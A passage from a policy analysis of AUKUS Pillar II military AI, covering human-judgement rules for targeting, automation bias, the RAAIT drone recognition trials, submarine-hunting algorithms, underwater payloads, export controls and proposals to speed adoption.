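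These American rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the new version has appeared. The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk to American troops, "allies, and partners" if a hurried revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

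Five days after Trump's order, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The draft would make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. While the bill was still before Congress, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for it to include strong guardrails.

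The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) covers all AI for the department's use, from research to decommissioning, whereas the American directive is about weapons. At every stage a named official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for the system, and the department must document each handover to the next official. That officer also chooses a "control model", which can range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. The policy describes human judgement as central but does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Australia also did not join the 42 states that advocated such control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove.

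Read literally, the three countries' formulas require different things. A commander could exercise judgement entirely in advance, by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Control suggests that somebody can still intervene after the release. Accountability establishes who answers for the outcome, but not how much that person had to know or do. According to The Cove, the formulas are closely related because they all rest on the same law of armed conflict. Commanders may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians.

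The differences affect operations when the countries share a targeting system. At Project Convergence, an American-led exercise, a British drone found the target and an Australian drone struck it. The published accounts do not give the AI officer's nationality. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from a partner's model and has to ask a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australians in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. If that is right, a country that uses a partner's model also adopts some of that partner's policy.

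Scholars cited in The Cove ask whether a targeting aid needs a fresh legal review each time its developers update the model. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges Australia and Britain to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. RAAIT is supposed to produce updated models in under ten hours, which is hardly enough time for lawyers to fully review each version. They could instead approve the retraining procedure once and limit what it may change, for example by forbidding new types of target. The governments have not published such a rule for RAAIT.

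### Speed and human judgement

One aim of the 2024 trial was to shorten the time it takes to sense a target, decide how to respond and respond. Critics object that this leaves people too little time to think. In The Cove's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. At 90 seconds each, the 59 alarms in the earlier illustration would take one officer almost an hour and a half. A faster detector adds alarms to that queue, and the obvious way to catch up is to spend less time on each one.

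People in a hurry also tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. The Cove gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that helped produce target lists in Gaza. Journalists reported in 2024 that personnel approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the reports' figures baseless and said its systems aid human analysts rather than replace them.

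Speed can also do harm on a larger scale. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* argues that in a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea, rapid alerts could build momentum faster than diplomats could respond. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns of "underexplored escalation risks" in the partnership's AI-enabled payloads for underwater vehicles.

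The governments reply that the technology supports human decisions and does not make them. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* reports that Australian defence officials describe AI as a decision aid and say commanders remain accountable. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Critics question whether that person has time to do more than agree with the AI, which neither answer addresses.

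A better reply is that faster searching can leave more time for judgement. If a target stays within reach for ten minutes and people need eight to find it, they have two minutes to decide, but they have nine if a model finds it in one. This works only if commanders use the nine minutes, but the aim at Project Convergence was to shorten the whole sequence, including the decision. An army that wanted to protect the officer's time would have to set it aside by rule.

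The Strategist suggests thresholds at which a person must review an AI system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. It cites the American senior review as a precedent, although that review takes place before officials develop and field a weapon, not during a crisis. The Cove proposes that a second person approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, with a fixed limit on how long approval can delay the strike.

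The partners could also measure the problem in their own trials by recording how long each officer took to decide and how many alarms they refused. In the illustration above, an officer who saw only the first drone's alarms and refused none would have approved about 50 strikes on the wrong objects.

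## Faster adoption: from trials to equipment in service

A drone swarm that works for three weeks on Salisbury Plain is of no use to a commander whose own unit doesn't have one. The governments promise faster adoption more often than anything else, but "accelerating" could refer to any of four stages:

1. **Research.** Scientists build a model and test it on stored data.
2. **Demonstration.** Scientists or soldiers use it in the field for a few days or weeks.
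3. **Funded national programme.** A government gives it a budget, a responsible official and a delivery date, usually with a contract.
4. **Equipment in units' hands.** A regular unit owns it and has trained operators, spare parts and someone to update the software.

Suppose a programme needs two years for research, three for demonstrations, two to agree a budget and contract, and one for delivery. Halving the research time would cut the eight-year total by only one year. If nobody funds the programme after the demonstrations, the equipment never arrives, however quickly the demonstrations were completed. Retraining a model in under ten hours, the milestone that Kimberly Sablon described, is valuable to a unit that already has the drones, but it does not get drones to units any sooner.

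The third stage usually depends on national decisions. The Australian Industry Group calls AUKUS "simply a framework agreement" and says much of its practical effect depends on what the three countries develop and buy, separately or together.

### The promise for 2024

In December 2023 the defence ministers said they intended to integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024. This is the only stated aim of the AI work that includes both a stage of adoption and a year. But national programmes can include research programmes, so the ministers may have meant only that each country's laboratories would adopt the shared tools.

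During 2024 the governments signed the RAAIT agreement and took the technology to Project Convergence, but they announced no national programme that had adopted it. No public document since then names a programme, contract or unit that has received RAAIT technology. Soldiers have used it in experiments, most recently in March 2026, but there is no public sign that they took it back to their units. In their joint statement of 11 December 2025 (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting*, 2025), the ministers promised faster delivery of Pillar II projects but did not mention RAAIT. In June 2026 Luke Pollard still described faster integration as an aim of the agreement.

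Some adoption may have gone unnoticed, both because much of the work is classified and because a model can reach a unit as an update to software it already uses, without a new contract.

Secrecy does not fully explain the silence, however, because Britain has published a date for a more sensitive project. Project Scylla lets nuclear-powered submarines launch and recover underwater drones through their torpedo tubes, and the Royal Navy (2025) says it is part of Pillar II. The defence ministry plans a first usable version in the 2026–27 financial year, according to Scott's *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability*. If Britain can publish this about its submarines, it could name a programme that uses RAAIT without revealing how good the models are at detection. If the 2024 target meant a funded programme to equip units, the partners probably missed it.

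### Talisman Sabre 2025

RAAIT moved on to harder demonstrations. In July 2025 the partners took it to Talisman Sabre, a large exercise that Australia and the United States hold every two years. The Australian Department of Defence reports that the partners used autonomous air, land and maritime platforms to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at the Shoalwater Bay Training Area in Queensland. A military headquarters directed the work, which included simulated strikes and ISR missions along the coast.

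This was a broader task than finding armoured vehicles at Upavon. A landing force starts in ships, transfers to small craft and drives up a beach, so models have to recognise targets against open water, surf and land. A sighting from a vessel may also have to reach a drone or ground vehicle in time to be useful. The headquarters' role matters for adoption because its staff would have to direct these machines alongside everything else in a real operation.

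Delay is the easiest of the three results to measure. The organisers could have run the landing once against defenders with their usual equipment and once with RAAIT added, then compared how long each took. The department doesn't report such a comparison or say how many platforms took part. It concludes that the missions demonstrated "the potential of artificial intelligence and autonomy in future operations", which describes the second stage.

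### Why the submarine-hunting algorithms got further

Another AI system at the same exercise was closer to service. Crews of the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft look for submarines by dropping sonobuoys, which are buoys with underwater microphones that send sound back by radio. A submarine's machinery can produce faint, steady tones amid the noise of waves, ships and animals. Every extra buoy gives the crew more sound to examine, but an algorithm can go through all the recordings and direct an operator to the sounds most likely to come from a submarine.

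Dstl reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft by December 2023. The partners tested newer versions against each other in March 2025 at the US Navy's Exercise Black Widow. In July they ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A for the first time, with help from 11 Squadron, which flies the aircraft. Wing Commander Kate Conroy described the AI as "a helper, not a decider" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The department says the algorithms help crews locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but does not say how much faster.

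The aircraft was in regular service, but it carried the algorithms only for an exercise. The governments have not announced that any squadron now carries them as standard equipment. The Australian flight took place about nineteen months after Dstl's report, although both countries fly the same aircraft. Some of that time went into developing new versions of the algorithms.

The aircraft is probably the main reason this work got further than RAAIT. All three countries fly the P-8A, so developers can design for one set of onboard computers and one kind of data. Using one shared platform instead of three would reduce the 81 combinations in the earlier illustration to 27. The task is also narrow, and trained operators on board check the results. An algorithm for an existing aircraft has users ready for it and an organisation that already maintains and upgrades the equipment. Australia's military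 purchasing and maintenance group took part in the P-8A project, whereas a research laboratory organised the first RAAIT trial.

Hunting submarines is difficult for AI because water temperature and depth change how sound travels, and because good recordings of an opponent's newest submarines are scarce and secret. Political priority may also have helped the submarine work, since submarines are central to AUKUS. Still, RAAIT could copy the approach by starting with one drone that all three armies use, one camera and a short list of targets. It would give up some of the flexibility that Sablon described as "any combinations" to get a first version into service.

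### The first signature project

The ministers made a similarly narrow choice in May 2026 with their first signature project, which is to develop payloads (sensors, weapons and other systems) for underwater vehicles. The payloads are due from 2027. According to the UK government, each country will develop payloads with a different type of effect in the first phase, and all three will fit these payloads to their own vehicles. They will then develop and produce further payloads together. The project also includes shared standards and common control systems.

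A payload is a convenient joint product because engineers can check whether it fits and works on another country's vehicle. On 13 September 2026 the British uncrewed submarine Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 torpedo in Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) describes the firing as a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo, meant to show that the mechanical, electrical and software connections worked.

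*The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that the US Navy had approved the work in February, only seven months earlier. The torpedo firing was still a demonstration, but Project Cutlass will continue the work on Anduril's Dive-XL vehicle, according to *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (Naval Today, 2026).

By May 2026 RAAIT had been through three years of trials and had a signed agreement, so it was an obvious candidate for the signature project. The ministers chose another project, which suggests that RAAIT is a lower priority, at least for joint delivery. The fact sheet does not mention RAAIT or AI. RAAIT could still contribute to underwater vehicles. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so these vehicles have to do much of their work without an operator and might need AI models to recognise a mine or a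 damaged cable. RAAIT would then supply software for other projects and might never become a separate piece of equipment.

Shephard's *Five years on* names payload commonality, combat systems and electronic warfare as the likely next priorities. All three could use AI, but none is an AI programme, so AI may remain in the same position.

Public money has also gone to underwater projects. Rafidiarimanda links AUKUS trials to Australia's decision to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Shark vehicles. The trials may have helped, but Australia was already developing Ghost Shark with Anduril, so AUKUS was at most part of the reason. An AUKUS competition for maritime technology led to much smaller awards. Three Australian-based companies received A$6.2 million, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026), and three British companies shared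 £3 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*.

### Export rules and supplier preferences

Companies need permission to sell military technology abroad, and these export controls can cover software such as a recognition model. In September 2024 the three countries created what they call a licence-free defence trade environment. Approved companies and other organisations can exchange much military equipment, software and technical data within AUKUS without applying for a licence each time. In *Impact and effort* (United States Studies Centre, 2026), Sophie Mayo counts the alignment of export controls among Pillar II's successes.

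For AI, the new rules help most after the trials. Government laboratories were already exchanging models at Upavon in April 2023, well before the rules changed. A company that supplies a drone to all three armies has to support it for years and may need to send new models abroad every week. If each model needed a licence that took 30 days, being able to retrain one in ten hours would be of little use.

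The exemption has a list of excluded technologies, which still require licences. If a sonar is on the list, a company may need a licence to share the sonar's recordings as training data, even if the AI algorithm is exempt, because the recordings may reveal how well the sonar works. The exemption also does not remove secrecy rules or give a company access to another country's classified network.

National preferences may matter more as governments start to buy AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that in March 2026 the British government directed departments to prioritise UK suppliers of AI for national security. An Australian model could therefore be harder to sell to Britain, even if it is easier to send there than it was in 2023. Britain has a reasonable motive, since it would not want to depend on a foreign company to update a model during a war. But if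 all three governments favour their own suppliers, they will pay for some of the same work three times, which pooling was supposed to prevent.

### The British–American partnership of 2026

In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He said it would protect critical national infrastructure but gave no further detail (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). According to Business Quarter, the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will jointly work on AI and autonomous systems that can operate together across areas such as sea lanes and airspace. The governments have not published a detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

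The taskforce is the sort of organisation that could bring RAAIT into service in Britain. The UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* says the taskforce received £100 million, reports directly to the head of the armed forces and measures success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". Its American partner took part in the 2024 RAAIT trial. Australia is not part of the arrangement, and the page mentions allies but not AUKUS or RAAIT.

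Neither government has explained Australia's absence. Two countries can usually agree faster than three. Britain and the United States have also been working together on drone defence, and Scher (2026), in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*, reports that they signed a declaration in March to establish common data standards for it. Britain has a separate military AI partnership with Ukraine, and the UK government's published declaration on it lets the two countries extend the results to trusted allies if both agree.

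The danger for RAAIT is that Britain and the United States settle on data formats and testing rules before Australia has a say. Australia would then have to adopt their rules or pay for software to translate between the systems. The two governments could avoid this by using any standards the three countries have already agreed under RAAIT, but they have not said whether they will.

### What outside analysts would change

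Outside analysts have complained for some time that Pillar II lacks a clear purpose. Dean and Nason (2025) called it "a solution in search of a problem". Abraham Denmark and Charles Edel described its technology areas as "too broad and unfocused" in a 2025 CSIS report, according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*.

Bryce Barros, in his brief for ASPI, proposes that the partners start with a shared operational problem and agree on requirements. They would then check whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could meet those requirements, and run experiments only on the ones still unmet. For RAAIT, the problem might be to find landing craft 20 kilometres offshore within 15 minutes while an opponent jams satellite navigation. The partners would need new AI only if ordinary patrol aircraft couldn't do this. In that case, each trial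 would have a specific shortfall to fix, and a government would have a reason to buy the result.

The partners have already taken part of this advice. According to Mayo, they identified four operational problems in September 2024, including how to supply forces under attack. But a named problem is much less useful than a requirement with numbers and an official with the money to meet it. Barros would time delivery from the date a need is agreed, but RAAIT has no public date for that. More than three and a half years have passed since the Upavon trial without a publicly known delivery to a unit.

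Mayo also starts with military problems, but she looks to mature AI and autonomous systems for solutions. She suggests an AUKUS version of Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field thousands of uncrewed systems cheap enough to lose in battle. Australia and Britain could add production capacity, though Mayo acknowledges that the project could strain American industry. She also proposes connecting Pillar II with the Joint Fires Network, a US system that uses AI to combine battlefield data and help commanders choose targets. The network already has its own acquisition office, so RAAIT technology incorporated into it would have a route to funding.

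In its announcement of the brief, the United States Studies Centre says AI and autonomy should take "pole position" in Pillar II. Mayo is more cautious and says she is not asking the partners to abandon the other areas. Her plan would probably get equipment to units sooner than Barros's because it relies on existing products. But it could lead the partners to choose AI where more fuel or ships would help more. Barros's method guards against that, but the three militaries could take years to agree on requirements.

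Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, credits the partnership as a whole with building "the scaffolding for deterrence" and says it must now show that the scaffolding can bear weight. For RAAIT, the equivalent would be a unit that can use another country's model in routine work without a team of scientists present. The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* is more specific about how to get there, calling for defined routes "from lab to unit" and dedicated money for near-term delivery. RAAIT has no public route or dedicated funding of this kind.

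### The governments' answer

Officials reply that trials prepare for later purchases. The Royal Navy says Maritime Big Play is working towards a single fleet of uncrewed systems from all three countries. Besides the shared control software and common baseline, the partners plan a test environment for simulating operations. Captain Keith Taylor, who is responsible for the series in the Royal Navy, said the service was applying what it had learned to its growing number of underwater vehicles (Royal Navy, 2025). During Talisman Sabre 2025, for example, a team in Australia remotely operated a large uncrewed submarine in Britain.

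Agreeing on standards before buying equipment can save a lot of work. If the three AUKUS countries each bought four types of drone, each with its own data format, connecting every pair of the 12 types directly would take 66 converters. With a common format, each type would need only one, or 12 in all. Converters also tend to cost more when they are added after the purchase, because engineers have to change finished software and test it again.

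These savings depend on governments requiring the standards when they buy. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether governments do this for AI, because the "common standards" that let the teams exchange models on Salisbury Plain have not been named publicly. Naming them in the next drone contracts would let suppliers build to them and would not reveal what the models can detect.
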